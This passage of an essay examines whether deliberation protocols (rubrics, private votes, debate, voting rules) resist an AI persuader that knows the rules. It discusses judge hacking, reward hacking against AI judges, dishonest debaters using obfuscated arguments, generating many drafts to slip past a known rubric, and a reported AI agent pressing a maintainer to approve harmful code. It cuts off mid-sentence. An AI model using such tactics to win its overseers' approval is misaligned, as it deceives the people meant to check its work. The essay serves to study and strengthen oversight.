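# Whether deliberation protocols hold up against a persuader that knows the rules

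## What deliberation protocols are and which errors they were built to prevent

A deliberation protocol is a fixed procedure for deciding whether to accept a claim. Here, a judge is any person or AI model that must accept or reject the claim, and a panel is several judges who decide together. The protocol sets what the judges see, the order they see it in, the criteria they apply and how their verdicts combine into one decision. Juries, grant committees and hospital review boards all use such procedures. A judge or panel can err by accepting an unsound claim (false acceptance) or rejecting a sound one (false rejection).

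Procedure matters most when judges cannot check a claim for themselves, and people who supervise capable AI systems are often in that position. *Cognitive Science*, a page of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a model that produces text, code or actions, and human raters who know less about the task than the model does. Their ratings shape how the model behaves, but they may be unable to tell from reading code whether it will run. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 post, gives other examples of work that is hard to check, including a proposed experiment and a long research plan. AISI notes that the humans may have odd prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It treats the remedy as a problem of mechanism design, which means choosing rules under which imperfect participants still reach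 good results.

AISI's list covers unintended biases, which are errors in the judges' own thinking that nobody is trying to cause. Each part of a typical protocol is meant to prevent one or two of them.

### The parts of a protocol

A rubric is a list of criteria, fixed before anyone sees the arguments, that judges use to score a claim. Without one, a judge can form a general impression and find reasons for it afterwards, which lets features unrelated to merit, such as length, affect the score. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) defines verbosity bias as a tendency to favour longer answers whether or not the extra text improves them. The paper lists checklists and explicit decision criteria among the remedies that researchers have proposed for biased judgment.

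In a protocol with private votes before discussion, each judge commits to an answer before hearing the others. This counters conformity, the pull towards what the group seems to think, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion encountered. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, lets reviewers form their own assessments before they see anyone else's arguments. It also offers turn-taking, so that early arguments do not anchor the rest. Writing down first opinions is also useful because team discussion often hardens members' existing preferences when it should bring out facts that only one member knows.

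A devil's advocate is a participant assigned to argue against the favoured conclusion, whatever they believe. According to a Macmillan textbook chapter, the purpose is to expose weak assumptions. The role is mainly meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring information that supports what one already thinks.

Some protocols hide who made each argument so that judges can't defer to rank or reputation. When the source is a machine, this can also reduce automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents draft a constitution. Each agent writes three or four articles alone, then a secretary agent pools the articles and removes the names, and every agent responds to the anonymous pool. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses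 a simpler version in which five models each write an answer and the experimenters shuffle the answers before one of the five ranks them all.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. The format is meant to correct for one-sidedness, since a judge who hears only one well-argued case may never work out the opposing one. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the system argues for the answer it favours. Both formats leave the verdict to the judge. Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues' case for debate, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, therefore depends partly on good human input. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues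 reviewed judges' mistakes and attributed 8% of the wrong verdicts in each format partly to rhetoric and style.

The last component is a voting rule, which combines several verdicts into one. It may require a majority or unanimity, or weight each vote by the judge's stated confidence. Majority voting lets the other judges outvote an error that only one judge makes, and it avoids the pressure that builds when everyone has to agree. It does not correct an error that most of the judges share.

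### A panel of three

Suppose a town's waterworks asks an AI system to redesign how it adds chlorine to the supply. The system proposes a new schedule and claims it will cut chlorine use by a fifth while keeping the water safe. The evidence comes from simulations that nobody at the waterworks could repeat. An engineer, a finance officer and a public-health doctor must accept or reject the proposal, and they work as follows.

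1. Before the proposal arrives they agree on a rubric of four questions, each scored from 0 to 5. Does the evidence cover unusual conditions such as floods and heatwaves? Does the proposal name the ways in which it could fail? Do the savings follow from the figures given? Could staff go back to the old schedule within a day? A judge should vote to accept only if every score is 3 or higher.
2. Each judge reads the proposal alone, scores it and casts a private vote.
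3. They draw lots for a devil's advocate, who argues against whichever verdict is ahead.
4. All three discuss the proposal.
5. They vote again, and two votes out of three decide.

Suppose a proposal is unsound because its simulations left out floods. The engineer likes its sixty pages of charts and would have accepted it, but the first question on the rubric prompts him to check for floods. The doctor noticed the gap but thinks it lies outside her field. She might have kept quiet if the engineer had spoken first, but she has already written down her doubt. Even if all three had voted to accept, the devil's advocate would still have a reason to go back and look for omissions. Each of these corrections depends on the flaw being visible to a careful reader.

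### How well the parts work against unintended bias

The evidence for devil's advocacy is the oldest. Valacich and Schwenk review more than twenty years of work on it in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects...* and report that groups performed better with it than with expert-based approaches without conflict. The same was true of dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan. People judging alone also did better after hearing a devil's advocate. The comparison with expert-based approaches suits the waterworks fairly well, because a panel that accepts an AI system's recommendation unchallenged is using such an approach without conflict.

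*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 human judges and several AI judges. The human judges answered a question independently, read a debate between two AI systems and answered again. Under majority vote, the share of correct group decisions rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Some of these judges then discussed the question in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. These results suggest that a panel loses little by counting independent votes without a discussion. They don't show that private voting prevents conformity, because the improvement came from reading the debate.

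Conformity is clearer in the panels of AI judges. Carro and colleagues built panels from three copies of one model and instructed the copies to hold different background beliefs. When the copies discussed the question without having to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, against 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, while panels that simply voted finished at 53.8%. In these panels, the consensus requirement produced the conformity that private votes and majority rule are meant to prevent. Seven-judge panels made up of different models did gain from discussion.

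*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is the study that comes closest to the position of a human overseer. It reports two experiments in which people judged an AI system's answers. Participants in both were told that the system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which was accurate, since it was right on 75% of the questions.

In the smaller experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions with help from a chatbot. Half of them first read arguments for both answers, written by the same model, which amounts to a one-round debate. The researchers measured how far each person then moved towards the answer the model gave when asked directly. People who had seen both arguments moved by an average of 1.07 in log odds (the logarithm of the probability of an answer divided by the probability against it), and the others by 1.60. Someone who started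 at 50% would end at about 74% with the first shift and about 83% with the second. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the people who saw both arguments were also more often right on the questions the model got wrong.

The simple procedure reduced deference but did not produce better judges overall. Accuracy was 73% with the two arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance, and the model alone scored 75%. The people who saw both arguments also gave slightly worse probability estimates, probably because a source that is right three times in four is usually worth deferring to. Making judges more sceptical of a mostly reliable system is likely to make them reject some correct answers too.

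The larger experiment gave judges more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The subjects were contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language that almost nobody knows. For each question a participant

- gave a first probability for each answer,
- read the answer and reasoning of GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, and gave a second probability,
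- spent about twenty minutes researching the question online, without the help of AI, and gave a final one.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. This guidance was the protocol under test, and it did not improve final accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. A separate group of ten people who used a search engine and saw no AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants who saw one. The group of ten is far too small to support a firm conclusion, but its results give no sign that seeing the model's answer helped.

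During the research, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the later wave of participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the shorter conference version of the paper, quotes some of the participants' accounts. After twenty minutes in an unfamiliar field, one participant had found nothing that disputed the model's answer and took that as support for it, writing: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

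The guidance was partly to blame for the failure. Subject experts reviewed the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly and thought that only 39% of its suggested lines of research would have helped a non-expert find the mistake. Recchia and colleagues limit their null result to the simple protocols they tried, but they worry that, under other protocols too, a judge who guesses what the AI system would say may lean towards that answer before any procedure begins. Hiding the source would not prevent this.

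### A bias and a persuader

GPT-4 had no stake in the verdict in that experiment. It gave the answer it arrived at, and the errors came from the participants' own habits of mind. Protocols were designed for this situation and have an advantage in it, because a bias does not adapt to the procedure. If the waterworks panel votes in private, conformity does not take a new form to get around the change, and the engineer's weakness for long documents does not adjust to the rubric. A designer can identify an error, add a step that blocks it and measure what remains, and the measurement will hold for as long as the judges stay much the same.

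An informed persuader is a party that wants a particular verdict, knows the protocol and plans its messages around each step. Liu and colleagues distinguish anchoring, a bias in the judge, from an argumentative style designed to exploit that bias. That style can change when the protocol changes. Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval through the judge's errors rather than by being right.

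Having a goal, knowing the rules and being more capable than the judges are separate properties, though discussions of this danger often conflate them. In the smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the model scored 75% on questions where unaided participants scored 55%, so it was more capable than they were, but it had no goal of winning a verdict. A grant applicant who has read the funder's scoring sheet has a goal and knows the rules, but may be far less expert than the reviewers. Knowing the rules is also harmless in itself, since an applicant with a sound project will use the scoring sheet to make its merits easy to find.

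A system can also adapt to the rules without reading them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe how, when developers train a model on an AI judge's scores, the judge is fooled into giving high reward that the model has not earned. Training favours whatever the judge approves, including answers it approves by mistake, so the model can behave as if it knew the judge's weak points although nobody described them to it.

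In AISI's description of the setting, the model is more capable in the sense that it has more expertise in the task, which is different from skill at persuasion. A system could understand water chemistry better than anyone at the waterworks and still write unpersuasive proposals.

If this system knows more than the engineer but has no preference about the outcome, the panel faces only its own errors, the kind its procedure can catch. If the system's developers rewarded it each time a panel adopted one of its plans, it may press for acceptance, but if it hasn't seen the rubric, it could argue points that nobody scores. Once it has seen the rubric, it can write a passage for each of the four questions and answer the devil's advocate's most likely objection before the lots are drawn. Whether those passages would convince an engineer, a finance officer and a doctor depends on how capable the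 system is, and a clumsy one could fail even after seeing the whole protocol.

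## The objection that a persuader can optimise within the rules

Critics of deliberation protocols can grant that a good procedure reduces unintended bias. They object that this is poor evidence that the protocol will hold up against a persuader that knows the rules, because such a persuader can get a wrong verdict without breaking any of them.

1. Researchers validate protocols on errors that nobody aims, such as anchoring and conformity.
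2. A published rule tells the persuader what suffices. Once the waterworks panel announces that a score of 3 on every question earns a vote, the system knows what it has to cover and what it can leave out.
3. Many different messages comply with any given rule, and the persuader can send whichever one it expects to work best.
4. A more capable persuader searches more widely. It can write more versions and predict the judges' reactions more accurately.
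5. Judges trust a verdict more when they have followed a procedure to reach it.

If this is right, judges using a protocol will accept more unsound claims from an informed persuader than we would expect from the protocol's test results. They will also be more confident in those mistakes than they would be without a protocol, and may skip checks they would otherwise make.

*Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, compares an AI system that generates many replies and picks the most persuasive to a politician with a team of speechwriters. It adds that, unlike people, AI systems do not tire or worry about their reputations. An applicant who prepared twenty versions of a proposal to see which one would get through might be embarrassed if anyone found out.

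### Twenty drafts of one proposal

Suppose half of the proposals that reach the waterworks are sound. Sound proposals pass the rubric 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. Out of 200 proposals, 90 sound ones and 10 unsound ones will pass, so a proposal that passes has a 90% chance of being sound.

Now suppose the AI system writes 20 versions of every proposal and submits one that it has worked out would pass. Assume for the moment that the versions are independent, so each version of an unsound proposal has its own 10% chance of passing. The probability that all 20 would fail is 0.9^20, or 12.2%, so an unsound proposal passes 87.8% of the time. A sound one passes almost always. Out of 200 proposals, about 100 sound ones and 88 unsound ones pass, so a proposal that passes has a 53% chance of being sound, compared with 50% before the panel reads anything.

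| Versions written | Unsound proposals that pass | Chance that a passing proposal is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 90% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 71% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 61% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 53% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50% |

The rubric and the judges were no worse than before, but a panel that still relied on the original test would expect 10 unsound proposals among every 100 it passed and would have about 47. If honest applicants sent in their first attempt and only the unsound proposals went through 20 drafts, the chance that a passing proposal was sound would fall slightly further, from about 53% to 51%.

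Assuming that each version passes or fails independently is generous to the persuader. Twenty versions of one proposal rest on the same simulations, and if those simulations left out floods, every version has the same gap. In the extreme case, all the versions pass or fail together, and the extra ones don't help the persuader.

An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose the rubric exposes the flaw in 80% of unsound proposals however the system words them, and each draft has an even chance of hiding the flaw in the other 20%. A single draft still passes 10% of the time on average. Twenty drafts raise the figure to about 20%, and further drafts cannot raise it above that. If the versions of sound proposals remain independent, a proposal that passes then has about an 83% chance of being sound. The twenty correlated drafts help the persuader about as much as two independent ones would.

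The persuader's gain therefore depends on how many unsound claims the rubric catches regardless of wording. A test that scores one draft of each proposal cannot measure this, since it would give the same 10% for a rubric that fails under repeated drafting as for one that mostly holds. A persuader that knows the rubric also has some control over the correlation, because it can vary the evidence its drafts cite, the risks they admit and the savings they promise, as well as their wording.

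The calculation also assumes that the system knows for certain which drafts would pass. Suppose it predicts the panel's verdict correctly only 80% of the time. Out of 100 drafts of unsound proposals, 10 would pass, and the system picks 8 of them. It also wrongly picks 18 of the 90 that would fail. A draft it picks therefore has an 8 in 26 chance of passing, or about 31%, and a proposal that passes has a 76% chance of being sound. That is much better for the panel than 53%. Publishing the rubric might therefore matter, since a persuader with no idea how the panel judges would have to pick a draft at random, which would have a 10% chance of passing. Unlimited resubmissions remove this protection, because the system can keep trying.

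### Earlier statements of the worry

Irving and Askell (2019) raised the problem for debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Debate relies on the hope that the most convincing argument available will also be true and useful, and they thought this would depend on the judge. A judge who gives up a bias once a debater points it out could reach answers they would never have found alone. But if the judge has a strong confirmation bias, they might accept misleading evidence and then refuse to hear why it misleads. With such a judge, Irving and Askell wrote, "an optimal debate agent might be quite malicious". They proposed experiments in which people would play both debaters and the judge, because AI systems could not yet hold a useful debate in ordinary language.

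On this view, debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and makes the errors of weaker judges worse. Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition and did not know whether people are above or below it.

Irving and Askell saw that an experiment could give false reassurance. If researchers picked debaters at random, honesty might win only because those debaters were bad at lying, and with practice they might learn to lie successfully. Irving and Askell therefore wanted researchers to train the debaters before measuring the judges, although even then nobody could be sure that a better dishonest strategy did not exist.

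The researchers' own informal trials had this weakness. In one, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and, at the end, one real pixel from each debater. The honest debater usually won. But the judge could also expose the liar by giving each debater fifteen seconds to name as many details as they could, because people find it hard to invent consistent details that fast. An AI system may not find this hard, so a protocol that relied on the trick could work in laboratory trials with people and fail when used with AI debaters. In a trial on a question from theoretical computer science, a lay judge believed the liar because the judge had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed. In another debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side.

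AISI points to a later example, from human studies that Barnes reported at OpenAI in 2020. Dishonest debaters could win within the rules by using ambiguous language or by building obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to find. Barnes and Christiano responded to the ambiguity by adding a form of cross-examination to the rules. The example supports the objection but also suggests its limits, since a protocol's designers can respond to an exploit once they have seen it.

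Paul Christiano and Wei Dai discussed the problem on a much larger scale. In *decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who want to work out what they value while AI systems compete for money and power on their behalf. Persuasion makes it hard to separate deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but in the same conversation each can select facts, mislead the other and play on the other's fears. Each also has a reason to become more capable quickly, either to manipulate the other or to avoid falling behind. Christiano suggests that they could deliberate apart for a long time, or agree in advance to avoid certain kinds of manipulation, but he expects the result to be messy.

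In reply, Dai worried that persuasion could become powerful enough to block deliberation altogether. Alice would be unable to tell whether Bob, or an AI system speaking for him, was arguing in good faith. Small groups whose members trusted one another could still reason together but could not pass on what they learned, because outsiders would suspect manipulation. The equivalent failure for a panel is false rejection. If the waterworks panel learns that a polished proposal is as likely to be unsound as sound, it may start turning down good ones.

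Dai also objected that an agreement to avoid manipulation requires someone to define manipulation and enforce the definition, and he thought almost nobody was working on either. A protocol has the same difficulty, since its author can forbid only the moves they can describe. Dai guessed that failures of deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% from harder ones. Both estimates include people who talk themselves into bad ideas without a persuader, and neither man offered data for them. Despite his lower estimate, Christiano rated the problem as comparable in importance to AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want) and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment.

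### Whether AI systems are better persuaders than people

Superhuman persuasion was speculative when Christiano and Dai had this exchange, but experiments have since tested a limited form of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

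The AI systems moved participants 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary crowd workers did. They beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped to choose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters then returned, practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led this group by 4.1 points.

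A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's lead in the policy conversations seems to have come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up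 was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

These results only partly support the premise about capability. They show that AI systems can out-persuade skilled people in text, and that an audience may not screen out false claims. But the participants were giving opinions on policy, with no duty to reach a correct verdict, no rubric and no devil's advocate. The experiments also did not test a search through many drafts for the one that best fitted a known rule. The length limit is encouraging for protocol designers, because the waterworks could cap proposals at two pages and give its judges a week to read them. But the cap would not make the persuader weak, since even under limits the AI matched coached debaters, who moved people by almost 10 points.

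Choosing judges who know the subject may not help much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The AI's effect did fade with time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. A panel that votes on the day of the discussion therefore faces the full effect, and might gain from voting again months later if it can reverse its decision.

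AI systems have also tried to influence people outside such studies. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent had pressed a real software maintainer to approve harmful code and that the maintainer had refused.

### Which premises could be false

Most experiments on debate and consultancy include a persuader with a goal, so it is too sweeping to claim that researchers test protocols only on errors that aren't meant to mislead. That claim does fit the work of Recchia and colleagues, whose model had no stake in the verdict. But the debate and consultancy experiments may lack a persuader that has studied the protocol and had many attempts at beating it, and a fixed script of misleading arguments cannot replace one.

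It is also unclear how much a published rule reveals. The system can learn from the waterworks rubric that the judges will ask about floods, but not what the doctor will accept as a 3. If she accepts only simulations that she can have someone else rerun, the easiest way to earn the score may be to do the work. Experiments are needed to settle whether a persuader can satisfy a rubric without merit, and the answer may differ by criterion.

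The premise about choosing the best message is closer to a mathematical point. A persuader that can predict the judges' decisions better than chance will gain something by choosing among drafts, as long as the drafts don't all pass or fail together. The size of the gain has to be measured, and in the examples above it ranged from almost nothing to enough to make a rubric nearly useless. It also depends on how many messages the rules allow, and economic models of persuasion are relevant here.

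A more capable persuader can probably search through more drafts, but that helps only if some version of an unsound proposal can pass. The judges could also have an assistant as capable as the persuader, which might recognise a draft chosen for its effect on them because it could make the same prediction about how they would react. The objection is strongest where the persuader is far more capable than everyone on the judges' side, including their AI systems.

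The premise about trust is plausible but untested. Recchia and colleagues found that confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers grew both with and without the guidance, so their result does not support the premise. A simple, direct test would be to give two groups the same arguments and verdict, tell only one group that a panel had followed a strict protocol, and ask both how confident they were and whether they wanted a further check. If the groups answered alike, an informed persuader could still defeat the protocol, but the judges would be no more confident in the wrong verdict than they would have been without it.

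## The reply that rules leave the persuader less to work with

Defenders of protocols can accept that an informed persuader will look for the message that best fits the rules. They reply that the persuader would also search without rules, and would then have many more messages to choose from.

Suppose the waterworks had no procedure. The AI system could choose the topic, and write about savings without mentioning floods. It could present its case at any length, before anyone raised a doubt. It could approach the finance officer first and leave that officer to persuade the others. It could also set the standard of proof, by arguing that the panel should adopt the schedule unless someone can show that it is dangerous.

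A protocol takes these choices away. The rubric sets the topic and the standard of proof, all three judges read the proposal alone before anyone discusses it, and a page limit would set the length. Learning the rules doesn't give the system these choices back, since a system that knows about a two-page limit must still keep to it.

If a rule does not change how judges react to each message, the best message it allows cannot be more persuasive than the best message overall. But rules can change how judges react. A rubric may help judges by making them look for floods, or harm them by making them trust whatever passes, as the objection claims. A rule can also stop an honest applicant from making a point that the judges need to hear. A rule therefore has to reduce the judges' errors, counting false rejections as well as false acceptances, and not just make persuaders less successful.

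Economists have shown that rules can leave a persuader less to work with. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, found that, under certain circumstances, limiting an informed party's freedom to choose which of its information to disclose makes the disclosures more informative and leads to better decisions.

Defenders also say that a protocol is worth having if judges let through fewer unsound proposals with it than without it, even if they still let through many. Twenty independent drafts made the waterworks rubric nearly useless, but the same system could also write twenty drafts for a panel that had no rubric.

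This is a fair standard for choosing between procedures, but it is too low for deciding whether to hear the persuader at all. A protocol should also beat a policy in which the panel rejects everything the system proposes.

### A judge who announces a rule

The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein built two models in which a judge commits to a rule and a persuader that knows the rule tries to win acceptance. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), the persuader describes its case and the judge then checks one part of it. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), the persuader chooses which evidence to show.

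The 2006 paper begins with an election that has ten voters. Someone who knows all their views tells you that three support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, you might take the three as typical and conclude that A is ahead. If the speaker is trying to convince you that A will win, the same statement is weak evidence, because they could have picked three supporters whatever the other seven thought.

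Both papers analyse a request that depends on two qualities. At the waterworks, these might be how well the new schedule copes with floods and how well it copes with heatwaves. Each quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and the request is sound if the two values add up to at least 1. Half of all requests are sound. The judge can check only one value, and the persuader chooses which one to show. (In the 2004 model the judge decides what to check, but the best rule amounts to the same thing.)

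A judge who took the evidence at face value would accept any value of 1/2 or more. The persuader will show the higher of its two values. Every sound request has at least one value of 1/2 or more, so this judge never rejects one. But the judge also accepts an unsound request if either of its values reaches 1/2, which happens in a quarter of all cases.

Suppose the judge raises the threshold to t. If we draw the two qualities as the sides of a square, the unsound requests that pass fill two triangles with combined area (1 − t)². The sound requests that fail have both values below t, and they fill a triangle with area (2t − 1)²/2. The total error is smallest when t is 2/3.

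| Rule | False acceptances | False rejections | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the persuader, check the first quality, accept at 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Let the persuader show one quality, accept at 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Let the persuader show one quality, accept at 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 1/6 |

No other rule does better, even if it uses chance. Suppose a sound request has both values at 0.6. An unsound request with values of 0.6 and 0.27 matches it on the first quality, and another with 0.27 and 0.6 matches it on the second. One of the unsound requests would therefore pass any single check that the sound request passes. This means the judge must get at least one of the three wrong. If the rule uses chance, the three probabilities of error must add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle. They arrange such trios, without overlap, into three groups. Each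 group adds at least 1/18 to the judge's probability of error, so the total is at least 1/6.

The figure of 1/6 is calculated for a persuader that knows the threshold and never makes a mistake. A more capable one could do no better, because it has only two values to choose between. This is a strong answer to the worry that capable persuaders search more widely, at least where the rules leave so few options.

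The persuader's self-interest even helps the judge. If the persuader showed one of its values at random, the judge's best threshold would be 1/2 and the error would be 1/4. Because it shows the higher one instead, a judge who expects this can infer that the hidden value is lower. The request is sound one time in three when the persuader shows 0.6, half the time at 2/3, and three times in four at 0.8. A rule designed for a strategic persuader therefore works better than one designed for a naive persuader, although a fifth of the requests it accepts are still unsound.

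Another example in the 2006 paper shows how a rule can remove choices without rejecting sound requests. Suppose the schedule is tested under five conditions, and each test is as likely to support it as not. The schedule is sound if at least three tests support it, but the system can show only two. If the panel accepts any two favourable tests, it errs whenever exactly two of the five are favourable, which is 10 of the 32 possible combinations, or 31%.

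The best rule that Glazer and Rubinstein found divides the tests into a group of three and a group of two, and accepts only a favourable pair from the same group. Any proposal with three favourable tests has at least two in one group, so every sound proposal can still pass. Only 4 of the 10 unsound combinations can pass, which lowers the error to 12.5%. Even if the system knows how the panel has grouped the tests, it can't move a favourable result from one group to the other.

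### Chance, and the temptation to drop the rule

The two papers reach different conclusions about rules that use chance. In the 2004 model, chance is sometimes essential. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses gave different accounts, and a court has time to investigate only one. If each testimony can take one of three forms, and all nine combinations are equally likely, the best fixed rule errs in 2/9 of cases. If the court instead makes the lawyer describe both testimonies and tosses a coin to decide which to investigate, it errs in 1/6 of cases, because a lawyer with a false account doesn't know which half of it the court will check.

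Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, with two qualities and a finite number of possible cases, the judge never needs any randomness beyond a fair coin. They also show that the best rule is wrong in at most a third of cases, however likely the different cases are. If a share d of requests are sound, rejecting every request is wrong in a share d of cases, and checking one of the persuader's two claims at random is wrong in at most (1 − d)/2. The smaller of these error rates is always 1/3 or less.

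In the 2006 model, where the persuader picks the evidence, the judge never needs to decide at random. A rule might accept a certain piece of evidence half the time. The judge should accept it more often if most of the persuaders who rely on it have sound requests, and refuse it if most have unsound ones. Either change makes the rule less random without increasing the error.

A published rule could still fail if the judge wanted to abandon it after hearing the persuader. In the 2004 model, Glazer and Rubinstein show that the persuader has a best strategy against the optimal rule they construct that gives the judge no reason to depart from that rule. In the 2006 model, they prove this for every optimal rule if the number of cases is finite. In the two-quality example, a judge who had promised nothing, but expected to see the higher value, would also accept at 2/3, since that is where a sound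 request becomes more likely than an unsound one.

This supports the reply, because a panel that cannot bind itself may still be able to use the best rule. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) reports that a series of later papers found other conditions under which the judge gains nothing from commitment. Hancart's *The (No) Value of Commitment* (2025) gives a more general condition for settings where the persuader has a finite number of strategies. Commitment adds nothing in these settings if small changes to the best rule cause only small changes in what the judge can gain.

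The result can fail when the judge has more than two options. Glazer and Rubinstein give a counterexample that can be applied to the waterworks. Suppose the panel can adopt a proposed schedule, run a limited trial of it or reject it. Of the proposals it receives, 40% deserve adoption and 60% deserve only a trial. The panel scores 1 for the right response, loses 1 for adopting a proposal that deserves only a trial or for running a trial of one that deserves adoption, and scores 0 for rejecting a proposal. Proposals that deserve only a trial come with evidence of their limits, which the system can show or hide. The system always prefers adoption to a trial and a trial to rejection.

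The panel's best rule is to grant a trial to any proposal whose limits the system admits and reject the rest. The system then admits the limits of every proposal that has them, and the panel averages 0.6 points. But the panel can then tell that a proposal without such an admission deserves adoption, and it will want to adopt it. If the system expects the panel to break its rule, it will hide the limits, and the panel can average at most 0.2 points. A panel with a middle option may therefore need someone to hold it to its rule, even when breaking the rule looks sensible in a particular case.

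### The burden of proof

So far, both kinds of error have counted equally. At the waterworks, a false acceptance could make people ill, while a false rejection would waste some chlorine. Suppose a false acceptance is c times as bad as a false rejection. The judge should then choose the threshold t that minimises c(1 − t)² + (2t − 1)²/2. At the minimum, 2t − 1 = c(1 − t), which gives t = (1 + c)/(2 + c).

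| Cost ratio c | Best threshold | False acceptances, as a share of all requests | Sound requests rejected | Accepted requests that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 11.1% | 11% | 80% |
| 2 | 3/4 | 6.3% | 25% | 86% |
| 5 | 6/7 | 2.0% | 51% | 92% |
| 10 | 11/12 | 0.7% | 69% | 96% |

The judge can make false acceptances as rare as they like, but only by rejecting more sound requests. Dai worried that people who feared manipulation would stop listening to good arguments. At a cost ratio of 10, even the best threshold rejects more than two thirds of sound requests.

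A badly chosen threshold can be worse than rejecting every request. If a false rejection counts as one unit of loss, a judge who rejects everything loses 0.5 units per request. When a false acceptance is 10 times as bad as a false rejection, a judge who keeps the threshold at 2/3 loses about 1.17 units per request, and one who raises it to 11/12 loses 0.42. The 2/3 threshold does worse than rejecting everything once a false acceptance is more than four times as bad. A waterworks that copied its rubric from a less dangerous field could make this mistake without noticing, since the rubric might have worked well there.

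All these thresholds put the burden of proof on the persuader. Judges reject by default and accept only if the evidence is strong enough, so missing evidence counts against the request. Without such a rule, a capable persuader can reverse the burden by asking judges what is wrong with its plan, and judges who know less than the persuader will often have no answer. The participant in Recchia and colleagues' study who took a fruitless search as support for GPT-4's answer would have had to reject that answer if rejection had been the default.

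Rejection by default makes sense only when the judges have a safe fallback, such as the waterworks' present schedule. If that schedule were already making people ill, rejecting a sound replacement could be worse than accepting an unsound one. When a false acceptance is half as bad as a false rejection, the best threshold falls to 0.6.

### What the judge can check

The calculations assume that the persuader can hide a value but cannot fake one. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) explains that if the judge cannot check anything, a persuader that always wants the same verdict and can say anything without penalty cannot move a fully rational judge. If some message worked, every persuader would send it, so the judge would learn nothing from it. In the example with two qualities, the judge would have to guess and would err half the time.

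Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested what difference checking makes. They recruited 540 students to play a game with two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9. One player, the sender, saw both cards and made a claim about them. The other player had to accept good hands and reject bad ones, while the sender earned a point for every acceptance. In one version, a hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11.

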